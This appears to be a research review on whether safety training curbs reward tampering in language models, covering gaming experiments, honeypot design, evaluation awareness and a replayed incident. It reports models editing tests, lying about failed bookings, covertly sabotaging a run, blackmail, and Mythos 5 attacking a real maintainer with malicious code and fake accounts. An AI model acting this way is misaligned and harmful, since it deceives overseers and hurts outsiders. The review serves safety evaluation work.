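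The training had its intended effects. The models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company. The original model gave harmful answers to 8.1% of harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, compared with at most 1.4% for the character-trained models. No model gave harmful answers to the same requests in plain words, so only the rewritten requests were useful for measuring harm.

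Character training didn't improve behavior on every test, even before any further training that could undo its effects. The character-trained models gamed less than the original model on School of Reward Hacks, but about as often on ImpossibleBench's software repairs. In agentic scenarios that give a model a reason to leak secrets or do worse, the assigned-rules model took harmful actions in 9.6% of runs and the bare-rules model in 6.5%, compared with 2.4% for the original.

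### When training rewards harmful answers

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics and penalized it for answering requests written in plain words. In some runs, they also replaced the helpfulness reward on the other prompts with a reward for following the constitution. The table gives the share of 313 held-out rewritten requests that received a harmful answer after 60 training steps.

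| | No constitution reward during training | Constitution reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 67% |
| Character-trained beforehand | 60% | 16–32% |

The 16–32% is a range over six single runs, while the other figures are averages. Each measure helped a little alone and the two together helped much more, but they mostly delayed the rise in harmful answers. After 120 steps, the character-trained models without the constitution reward gave harmful answers to 85–91% of the rewritten requests, compared with 92% for the original model. With the constitution reward, the rate had risen to 57–73% across the six runs.

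A control run used harmless requests instead of the rewritten harmful ones. Harmful answers rose only to about the original model's level, so most of the increase came from rewarding harmful answers, not from further training itself.

The character-trained models retained their rules, but at step 120 they reasoned that the rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers. For example, one reasoned that a shiv was only a small weapon. The original model reasoned that the rules did not apply before 34% of its harmful answers, and it often gave no justification. Putting the constitution back in the prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 runs tested, but most of the increase remained.

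The most surprising result came from removing the rule against harm. Khursheed and colleagues deleted it from the bare-rules constitution and the graders' instructions, then repeated the character training. Before the opposing training, the resulting model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the rewritten requests. After 60 steps of the opposing training, it did so for 58.7%, which is within the range of 55.0% to 64.3% for the three models with the rule.

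So the resistance to harmful answers didn't come from the rule about harm. It may have come from the other rules, for instance if training in honesty makes a model more careful in general, which would fit the general disposition account. Or it may have come from three additional stages of training, whatever their content. Khursheed and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, because their comparison model went straight from its public release to the opposing training. A second comparison model, given equally long character training on something irrelevant to conduct, would have helped. Without one, it isn't clear that the constitution caused even the drop from 82% to 60%.

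### When training rewards gaming

In the other opposing training, the models used tools in the coding environments that Redwood had built with exploitable graders. Khursheed and colleagues ran this gaming training three times each on the original model, the assigned-rules model and the value-grounded model. The last two had already gone through all three stages of character training. They excluded one assigned-rules run because its reasoning was missing on most turns.

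The original model's gaming rate on ImpossibleBench's short problems rose from 3% to 38%, although the models had instructions in the prompt not to write code just to pass faulty tests. The character-trained models also learned to game.

| Model | Runs counted | Short problems gamed after gaming training | School of Reward Hacks, with ordinary chat mixed in | School of Reward Hacks, with constitution questions mixed in |
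|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 38% | – | – |
| Assigned rules | 2 | 52% | 37% | 26% |
| Value-grounded rules | 3 | 13% | 37% | 24% |

A constitution that forbade gaming outright did not stop the models from learning it. It is much less clear whether character training reduced gaming. One character-trained model gamed more than the original and the other far less, but Khursheed and colleagues report that the gap between those two is no larger than the variation between repeat runs. Their counts of gamed tasks work out to about 29% across the five character-trained runs, against 38% for the original model. On the software repairs, the figures are about 15% and 19%. They plot the individual runs but give no intervals around the averages, so character training may have cut gaming by about a quarter or had no effect.

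A control again suggests that the reward is the cause. After the same amount of reinforcement learning on bug fixes with protected tests, the assigned-rules model gamed 0.5% of the short problems and the value-grounded model gamed 6.4%, though each figure comes from one run.

Khursheed and colleagues tested safety training while a model was learning to game. They added 125 short requests to every training step, about a quarter of the text the model generated. In one arm, these were questions about the constitution, some about not gaming a metric, and a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. The placebo arm had ordinary chat requests with a reward for helpfulness. On ImpossibleBench, the models trained with the constitution questions gamed at least as much as those trained with ordinary chat. On School of Reward Hacks, they gamed clearly less, at 26% and 24% compared with 37%.

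Since both arms had the same amount of added chat, that difference probably comes from the constitution reward. It appeared on single-turn text tasks, which resemble the constitution questions, and not on coding tasks. The earlier character training left a similar pattern. After gaming training alone, the character-trained models still gamed School of Reward Hacks about half as often as the original model did. This pattern is roughly what the context-bound account predicts, and it fits the refusal-of-harm account less well. However, these models had an explicit rule against gaming. A model with ordinary harmlessness training has no such rule, so it might not show even this reduction.

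The experiment also exposed a problem with using monitors to count gaming. Khursheed and colleagues gave transcripts of gamed tasks to three Claude models, which scored them for suspicious conduct. With the reasoning hidden, the weakest monitor caught 86% of the original model's gaming on the short problems but only 61% of the character-trained models'. If both groups had gamed equally often, this monitor's count would still have been 29% lower for the character-trained models. On the software repairs, all three monitors caught less of the character-trained models' gaming. The gap mostly disappeared on the 70 tasks that every model had gamed, so the character-trained models seem to have gamed tasks where gaming was harder to spot, rather than hidden it better. The ImpossibleBench gaming rates don't depend on a monitor.

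### Safety rewards in ordinary training

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI obtained a more encouraging result. They replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement learning run with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and avoidance of unnecessary risk. They compared the resulting model with a baseline trained only on the standard data, using the same amount of compute. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside its training data, and significantly better on 30. It gamed less on several evaluations, including School of Reward Hacks.

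The most relevant comparison used only conversations about health. On a test of gaming impossible coding tasks, the health-trained model scored 0.400 and the baseline scored 0.136 (higher is better). If the score is the share of tasks on which the model didn't game, gaming fell from about 86% to 60%. The context-bound account would not predict this improvement, because health conversations differ from coding tasks in both topic and format.

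Their placebo strengthens the case that the reward for good traits caused the improvement. The placebo used the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, compared with seven under the reward for good traits. However, the placebo is a control only for the multi-domain training, not for the health-only training that produced the coding result.

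Greater caution could explain part of the improvement, since refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations and declining an impossible task is usually right. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Capability didn't decline, and the score on a difficult software benchmark rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, so the results could still come from a lucky run.

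These findings conflict less with those of Khursheed and colleagues than they seem to. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not intend to reward gaming. Some of their standard tasks may have been exploitable, but every task was exploitable in the gaming training on Redwood's environments. A modest safety reward may change a model's behavior when there is little opposing reward, but have too little effect when gaming is rewarded at every step. The models and the rewarded behavior also differed, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the opposing reward alone.

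Eshuijs and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which more varied safety training was among the measures that limited the wider misalignment caused by gaming. This supports the idea that breadth of training matters, but limiting wider misalignment is different from reducing the gaming itself.

### Harmlessness data against flawed feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) comes closer to the usual kind of harmlessness training than a constitution with rules about cheese or a reward for fifteen good traits, both of which differ from it. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users, some of whom approved of bad conduct. In one setting, the users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to give it. In another, they disliked hearing that a booking had failed, and the model learned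 to lie about the booking.

The researchers then mixed two standard harmlessness datasets into every round of this training. This was not particularly effective, even when harmlessness data made up as much as 75% of the total. The result counts more against harmlessness training than a failure on coding tasks would, because the model was gaming its score in chat by saying plainly harmful things. That makes it hard to blame a change of format or a failure by the model to recognize the harm. The simplest explanation is that the reward for pleasing users outweighed everything else.

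Adding harmlessness training did improve the models' scores on public benchmarks of toxicity and flattery. In this case, the training would have appeared to work on this check even though the gaming continued.

Training aimed more directly at the gaming also had mixed results. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. A positive control can appear to work because the model has switched to a form of gaming that the experiment doesn't measure. Researchers should therefore score the control on the same broad set of exploits as the other arms.

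### How far this bears on tampering

All of these experiments measured gaming that was common by the end of training. In Khursheed and colleagues' work, the rate reached 13% to 52% in the character-trained models, which had a strong incentive to learn it. When gaming is this common, safety training has little chance to work by keeping the model from finding an exploit. Safety training might work much better against tampering that starts at one attempt in 10,000, for the reason given above. So failing to prevent common gaming is not strong evidence that the same training would fail against rare tampering.

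Some of the gaming was probably tampering. The models could edit visible test cases in half of the competitive programming problems they trained on, and editing tests is one way to pass an ImpossibleBench task. But Khursheed and colleagues did not count tampering separately, so it could have changed without the change showing in their totals.

The model and the training also limit the result. gpt-oss-20b has 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They ran character training only once for each constitution. The constitution questions they mixed in were single-turn, and the researchers suggest that multi-turn tasks with tools, or more of the questions, might have worked better. Their constitution also covered gaming explicitly, so it should have worked better against gaming than plain harmlessness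 training.

The larger difference is in what the training rewarded. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gaming and then tested for gaming. In the 2024 experiment, the models trained on lesser forms of gaming and then tampered in environments they had not trained on. Harmlessness training might fail to stop a model from learning the gaming that training rewards, but still stop it from moving on to more serious forms. The reduction that persisted on School of Reward Hacks is weak evidence for this. An experiment to test the idea would use the same arms, train them on gaming where tampering is impossible, and then test them in held-out environments where it is possible.

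## Agentic honeypots

To test whether a model will tamper in a setting it has not trained on, researchers have to give it a staged opportunity. They already use such honeypots for blackmail and sabotage, and have found several ways a low rate of misconduct can mislead.

### The parts of a honeypot

A honeypot for a model with tools has five parts: a goal, the tools, an improper shortcut, an honest alternative and a rule for scoring the outcome. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one set in a fictional project at an AI company. The model is a research agent whose goal is to see a training run through. It has already objected to the run, which would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. It can read colleagues' messages, edit files and post updates. The software loads a stored file without checking that it is the approved one, and the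 shortcut is to use this gap to quietly disable the experiment. The honest alternatives are to carry out the run or to refuse openly. A second model then reads the transcript and assigns it one of several outcomes.

Measuring several outcomes is important because a yes-or-no score for interference can make models look more alike than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of 20 but told the team each time.

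In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built honeypots from interchangeable parts. The tested models acted as research assistants in an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Each scenario specified the research aim, the method, whether the research would alter the tested model or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. By changing one part at a time, such as replacing a safety aim with the aim of better mathematics, the researchers could see what a model was reacting to.

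They found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The automated grader flagged some runs, but people read a subset of them and judged every flag to be a false alarm. False alarms make up a larger share of flags as misconduct becomes rarer. If a model tampers in 0.5% of runs and a grader flags all of those plus 1% of the clean runs, about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 also frequently refused the research tasks, which left fewer chances for sabotage.

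### What a tampering honeypot needs

In a blackmail honeypot, the model can secure its own survival or the success of a goal written into its prompt, and no score is needed. A tampering honeypot needs a reward, grader or score record that the model can reach, such as the test code in Wu and Tang's experiment. The model must also be able to learn that this target determines its score, and tampering should score higher than honest work is likely to. Otherwise, the model may leave the target alone because it lacks that information or has nothing to gain by tampering.

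| Part | Sabotage honeypot | Tampering honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Finish a research job the model may object to | Reach a high score on a task |
| Tools | Files, commands and messages | The same, with the grader or score record within reach |
| Improper shortcut | Spoil the job and report it as done | Alter the grader or the record |
| Honest alternative | Do the job or object openly | Do the task and accept the score, or report a fault in the grader |
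| Scoring rule | A judge reads the transcript for hidden changes | A program compares the grader and record with sealed copies |
| Matched version | The same job with nothing to object to | The same files, with no gain from altering them |

Tampering is easier to score than sabotage because a program can detect most changes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* uses a similar method. It plants shortcuts in a mock file system, and software flags any run in which the agent reads, writes or submits content from one of them. For tampering, the flags for reading and writing should stay separate, since a model may open a grader just to learn what the task requires.

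A model may change a grader for innocent reasons, such as fixing a bug, so the honeypot needs a matched version, like the non-hackable twins described earlier. The matched version tells the model that a protected copy elsewhere computes the score, so altering the file would not raise it. If a model alters the grader in 12 of 1,000 honeypot runs and 9 of 1,000 matched runs, most of the alterations probably have nothing to do with the score, and the honeypot's 1.2% rate greatly overstates reward tampering. Mentioning a protected copy may suggest to the model that someone expects cheating. To balance this, the honeypot can include a similar sentence stating that the file in the workspace computes the score.

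### Training on scenarios like the test

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across Kutasov and colleagues' three honeypots. To lower the rate, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use the unethical option.

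The rate fell only to 15%, although every transcript showed the assistant passing up a temptation much like those in the test. The researchers then generated responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often discussed the ethics of the shortcut, whereas the earlier ones had tended to ignore it. Training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%, and expanding that set from about 29 million to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the improvement from 15% to 3% seems to come from the content of the responses.

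Results on held-out audits, which cover a broader range of misconduct, did not improve as much as the drop from 22% to 1% would suggest. Training on the much smaller set of advice conversations mentioned earlier produced better audit results. Anthropic had also trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypots of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in other ways, and the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

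Developers use honeypots to estimate how a model behaves across a much larger set of temptations, and training on near copies of the honeypots can make that estimate wrong. Suppose a model gives in to 20% of all temptations, and training teaches it to recognise the honeypots' usual plot and behave well whenever it recognises it. If it recognises 95% of the honeypots and no other temptations, it will give in to only 1% of the honeypots but still give in to 20% of other temptations, and the developers can no longer use the honeypots to measure the problem.

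Khalifa and colleagues give an extreme example of behavior that depends on a cue. They trained two models with a sentence in the prompt that described a loophole in the checker, and the models exploited the loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence for testing, the models almost stopped exploiting it. Anyone who tested only without the sentence would have missed how often the models exploited the loophole when the sentence was present.

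Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a test when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, because the test then covers most of the problem. Tampering is too varied for a test to cover most of it.

### Keeping honeypots out of training

Researchers should assign honeypots to training or testing by family rather than by individual scenario. Two honeypots belong to the same family if they have the same plot, for instance an agent that can improve its score by editing a log, even when the company, names and wording differ. A random split of scenarios would put members of one family in both sets. Researchers should assign the families before anyone generates data, and preferably have different people or models write the two sets. In a study of harmlessness training, they should also remove every training example in which a model declines to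 touch a grader or score record, because otherwise the study would partly measure the effect of training directly against tampering.

Choosing between training methods can also contaminate a test. If a team tries 30 mixtures of safety data and keeps the one with the best honeypot score, it has partly fitted the mixture to the honeypot, even though the model never trained on the honeypot. Teams should hold back at least one family of honeypots until the final comparison.

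The way researchers develop a honeypot can also bias it against one arm. Lynch and colleagues developed their sabotage scenario by repeatedly revising it against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that another model's low sabotage rate may only mean that they hadn't found the version most likely to elicit sabotage from it. If a team revised a tampering honeypot until the comparison arm tampered, the safety-trained arm could look better even if both were equally prone to tamper. Developing the scenarios on a third model avoids this bias.

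Published honeypots can also enter a model's pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before the blackmail scenarios became public, so the scenarios could not have been in that data. For newer models, unpublished honeypot families are safer. Reporting scores separately for published and unpublished families would help expose contamination, since a model that does well only on the published ones has probably learned those tests from its training data.

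### Detecting evaluation awareness

Even without contamination, a model may recognise a honeypot as a test and behave differently as a result. The simplest way to detect this evaluation awareness is to search the model's replies and reasoning for remarks about tests. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% without reasoning and 17.1% with it.

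The tool that ran these scenarios could also rewind a conversation and try again, which it often did after a model refused or said it might be in a test. Rewinding helps find misconduct, but it makes rates harder to interpret, because some models get more chances to misbehave than others and the final version of the conversation leaves out the suspicions that prompted the rewind. Souly and colleagues therefore reported results for the final version, for any version, and averaged over all versions. Comparing two arms would be simpler with one attempt per run.

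A second method is to question models about transcripts. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. They also placed a transcript in a model's context and then questioned the model about it. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from whether it thought of the possibility while working.

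These comparisons helped to separate two ways a model can tell it is being tested: from the environment, such as unrealistic replies from tools, and from the task itself. The researchers built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it tasks drawn from real sessions at AISI. Models could barely tell the resulting sessions from the real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even in this realistic environment, they could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests.

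A tampering honeypot may have an advantage here, since coding tasks with tests are common in ordinary work. But the model has no reason to tamper unless it knows that something is scoring it, so some awareness of being scored is part of the opportunity. The measure is spoiled when the model suspects that someone is watching its conduct. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) supports counting these two kinds of awareness separately instead of reporting a single overall rate. It argues that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is for, and that a model is more likely to comply if it believes the test concerns its capabilities.

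A third method looks for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an evaluator. They computed a direction from the difference in internal activity, much as Wu and Tang did for shortcuts. In each of six open models, at the best layer, this direction ranked a randomly chosen benchmark prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen user prompt over 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark prompts contained no sign of awareness. Prompts with a stronger internal signal were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing, with correlations below 0.19.

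A model that doesn't mention being tested may therefore still represent the situation as a test. But benchmark prompts also differ from ordinary chat in style and subject, and the direction may partly reflect those differences. To show that awareness affects behavior, researchers need to change the internal signal and observe what the model does. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic tried this on Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and, in some cases, misbehave more. Even then it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

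### How awareness biases a comparison

Anthropic's fairly benign explanation for Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests is that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. The bias in the measured tampering rate is the same whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test of its conduct, *r* its tampering rate when it doesn't, and *k* the factor by which suspicion multiplies that rate. The measured rate is then *r*(1 − *a* + *ak*).

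A model with *r* = 1% and *k* = 0.1 that suspects a test in 20% of runs (*a* = 0.2) will tamper in 0.82% of them. If safety training raises its suspicion to 60% and changes nothing else, the measured rate drops to 0.46%. The training would appear to have cut tampering by 44%, although the model tampers as often as before when it suspects nothing. If *a* and *k* are the same in both arms, both measured rates are too low but their ratio is correct. The comparison therefore depends mainly on whether the arms differ in awareness.

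Safety training often uses artificial dilemmas, and a model that learns to behave well in them may also learn to recognize them. Transformer reports that features for fake or suspicious content grew stronger over the training of Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on honeypots. The pre-release Opus 4.5, which did not have that training, mentioned tests about half as often. This is consistent with honeypot training making models more aware of tests, but the models differed in too many ways to establish it.

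General training can have a similar effect. Heidari and colleagues followed the open Olmo 3 models through training and found that the internal signal was already present after pretraining, strengthened when the models learned to follow instructions, and then stayed about the same. A placebo arm would show whether a rise in awareness comes from the safety data in particular.

Excluding the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem of models suspecting one. It keeps the runs in which the model suspects a test but doesn't say so, and it may remove different kinds of runs from each arm. Whether a model mentions a test may also have little to do with whether it misbehaves. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the run in 7 of the 12 cases where it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't, though 20 runs are too few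 to show much either way.

### Replaying a real incident

If suspecting a trap can make a model behave better, believing that nothing is real might make it behave worse. AISI examined this after an incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a cybersecurity challenge that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it treated the people it targeted as part of the exercise.

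*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack by replaying the incident without internet access. Models on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers made such a summary from the point just before the model submitted the code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. The researchers tested nine different numbers of added statements, from zero to 16, and ran each 25 times.

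After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the attack rate did not fall. With all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in every run. Adding a further section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of simulation, although many real programmers use them. Every invalid reason the researchers observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They describe this as motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model states that it is in a simulation.

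The replay was itself a simulation. If Mythos 5 recognised this without saying so, it was right to discount the statements, and its persistence is weaker evidence. The original incident partly addresses this concern, because the model had access to the real internet and attacked a real person. The point at which a replay starts may also matter. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point and saw the attack in 83% of runs for Mythos 5 but only 0–13% for three other models. In AISI's replay, which began with the attack well under way, most of the models tested frequently continued it.

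AISI also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. These newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is better alignment. GPT-5.5 also made no attempts, but the main reason it gave for stopping was that the attack faced practical obstacles, so its result is poor evidence of restraint. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% that its tools' results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently had it believed them.

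### How far awareness can be checked

Researchers can make the tests more realistic and compare the arms' awareness of being tested, but neither check is complete. A model that can't tell two sets of transcripts apart when asked may still respond to a difference it doesn't report. Internal measurements need access to the model's activity, and the direction they use for awareness may capture something else. Suppressing that direction can also disturb the model in other ways. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* adds that a sophisticated model might sabotage only when confident of success, a possibility that no measure of awareness would settle.

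Several imperfect checks for test awareness are better than one. If the two arms mention tests equally often, recognise them equally well when asked and show similar internal signals, a difference in awareness is less likely to explain a difference in tampering. If the safety-trained arm is more aware on any of these measures, its lower tampering rate should be interpreted more cautiously.

### From blackmail and sabotage to tampering

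Whether results on blackmail and sabotage carry over to tampering depends largely on whether all three have the same causes. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training. They think that in situations the training had not covered, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct.

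Tampering probably comes more from training environments that reward it. Changing how a model expects an AI to behave will not necessarily break a habit that has repeatedly earned it a higher score. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim or believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to game environments that encourage gaming. Some of the benefits survived further reinforcement learning, but that training used harmlessness environments, not coding tasks with flawed graders. Altering a grader, unlike blackmail, may also have no obvious victim.

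Some sabotage is closer to reward tampering. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, Gemini replaced a file that the software relied on and then reported a normal run. A model that secretly altered its grader would act similarly. They also found models mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions, which falsifies a record that other people rely on. Because these models weren't raising their own scores, their behaviour is better evidence of whether a model would make and hide such a change than of how strongly a higher score would influence it.

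The Mythos 5 incident is closer in motive, since the model broke the rules to complete a task with a clear measure of success. Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish. A model that reasons this way might decide that a grader is broken, or only a mock-up, before changing it. Training to refuse harm would then have little effect, because the model would not regard the change as harmful. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect, because the researchers lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

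Running both arms on held-out blackmail, sabotage and tampering honeypots would test whether harmlessness training affects all three behaviors similarly. If it lowers the rates of blackmail and sabotage but not tampering, those two are poor substitutes for tampering. If all three rates fall by similar factors across several pairs of models, later experiments could use the more common kinds of misconduct as a guide to tampering and need far fewer runs.

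## Comparing chat tests with agentic tests

An ordinary chat test can't show whether harmlessness training reduces tampering, even though chat tests are inexpensive to run and most harmlessness training uses chat. The test contains no reward file, grader or score record that the model could alter, so every model has a tampering rate of zero, regardless of its disposition.

Suppose the comparison model tampers in 2% of 1,000 agentic runs and the safety-trained model in 1%. Adding 1,000 chat runs for each model would halve both rates without revealing anything new about either model. The models have no opportunity to tamper in those chat runs, so the runs should stay out of the denominator. Golechha and colleagues had a similar problem with a misalignment test in which a model could misbehave only if it could read a simple cipher. Most open models could not read it and scored 0%, so the researchers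 dropped the test.

A chat test can measure whether a model says it would tamper. The prompt can describe a score file and ask the model what it would do next, and a reply that proposes editing the file counts as stated tampering. To find out whether harmlessness training changes stated and actual tampering alike, researchers have to measure both in models with and without the training.

### The crossed design

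A crossed design tests each arm on a chat version and an agentic version of the same dilemma. For example, an assistant has to speed up a program and will probably miss the target if it works honestly, but it can edit the file that holds its score. In the chat version, the prompt describes this situation and the model writes what it would do, while in the agentic version the model has the files and tools and does the work.

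This gives four rates: the base rate *b* and the safety-trained arm's rate *s* in each format. The difference between the training's two effects is

(*b*<sub>agentic</sub> − *s*<sub>agentic</sub>) − (*b*<sub>chat</sub> − *s*<sub>chat</sub>).

Statisticians call the difference between training's effects on chat tests and agentic tests an interaction. If training lowers stated tampering by 12 points and actual tampering by 3, the interaction is 3 − 12 = −9 points, so training reduced tampering less when the model had to act.

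Researchers couldn't tell what caused a difference of that size from these two versions alone, because the versions differ in several ways at once. They can find the cause by adding versions that change one feature at a time.

| Feature | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model describes its next action | The model issues the action as a command |
| Several steps | One reply, with every fact in the prompt | Several steps, with the same facts available from the start |
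| Visible reward | The prompt doesn't mention a score | The prompt explains that the file sets the score |
| High stakes | The program is a practice exercise | A good score puts the program into use in a hospital |

Crossing all four features takes 16 versions, or 32 combinations of version and arm. Changing one feature at a time from a single starting version takes only five versions and ten combinations, but can miss effects that depend on two features together, such as stakes that matter only when the model has tools.

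The three accounts of what harmlessness training teaches lead to different predictions. If the context-bound account is right, the training's effect should shrink when tools or further steps are added. If the refusal-of-harm account is right, the effect should depend mainly on the stakes. If the general disposition account is right, the effect should appear in every version where the comparison arm tampers often enough for a reduction to be detectable.

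### How much the format changes behaviour

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, came closest to this design, but they tested only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and had no safety-trained arm. They wrote 94 conflicts in which the model could protect an assigned goal only by doing something harmful, and presented the same conflicts in several formats.

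| Format | Share of runs with the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Model describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Model issues its next action as one tool call | 73.8% |
| Several steps in a mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Same mailbox, but the model must work out which action protects the goal | 25.4% |
| Same mailbox, but the model must also find the facts | 2.8% |

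Asking the model for a tool call instead of a sentence raised the harmful rate by 26 points. The rate then fell as the model had more to discover, and in the last row it is well below the chat rate in the first. This doesn't show that the model is safer as an agent than in chat. In the last format, 84% of runs ended with the model neither taking the harmful action nor refusing it, so the low rate mostly reflects unfinished runs rather than restraint. The labels are also somewhat noisy. One of the researchers checked 30 of these runs by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 25.

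The same thing can happen with gaming. In a word game from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the researchers hid the solution at six levels of difficulty, from a file in plain view to an encrypted one deep in a crowded directory. Gaming fell at each level, and two of the five models gamed every run at the easiest level and none at any other. If the chat version of a tampering test names the score file, the closest agentic version should name it too.

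Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared words with actions more directly by giving five open models matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The model at 10%, Command R 7B, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate does not show that it was especially careful. The prompts with tools also named particular tools to use, which may account for some of the gap between chat and tool use.

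Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found in *Mind the GAP* that all six frontier models they tested sometimes refused a request in writing while making the forbidden tool call in the same run. This happened 219 times even when the prompt reminded the model to check that its actions were authorised. An agentic test that scored only the final message would count these runs as good behaviour.

These two studies concern harmful requests from users, but tampering usually involves no such request. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models doing harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, ask permission before a step the user may not want. All ten models asked less often when they carried out the task than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%. Pochampally notes that the tool version also hid the proposed action, changed the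 form of the answer and never mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop is unknown.

DelegationBench also shows how hard it is to change only one feature of a scenario. Of 24 pairs of scenarios meant to differ only in stakes or in whether an action could be undone, 13 also differed in something else. Removing the flawed pairs reduced the effect of stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol from 41.7 points to 12.0 and raised the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 to 100. Someone other than the writer should therefore check each pair before the runs begin.

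The gap between a model's words and actions may depend on how the model was trained, so measuring it once, in the comparison arm, may not be enough to justify using chat tests for everything else. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested models on the same moral dilemmas in two ways, asking which option a person in the story should choose and then asking the model to choose as that person. One open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, took an option it had judged wrong in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed screening. Two other models started from identical Llama 3.1 weights and differed only in their later training. Meta's version had the gap, but the test detected no gap in the version trained by the research institute Ai2.

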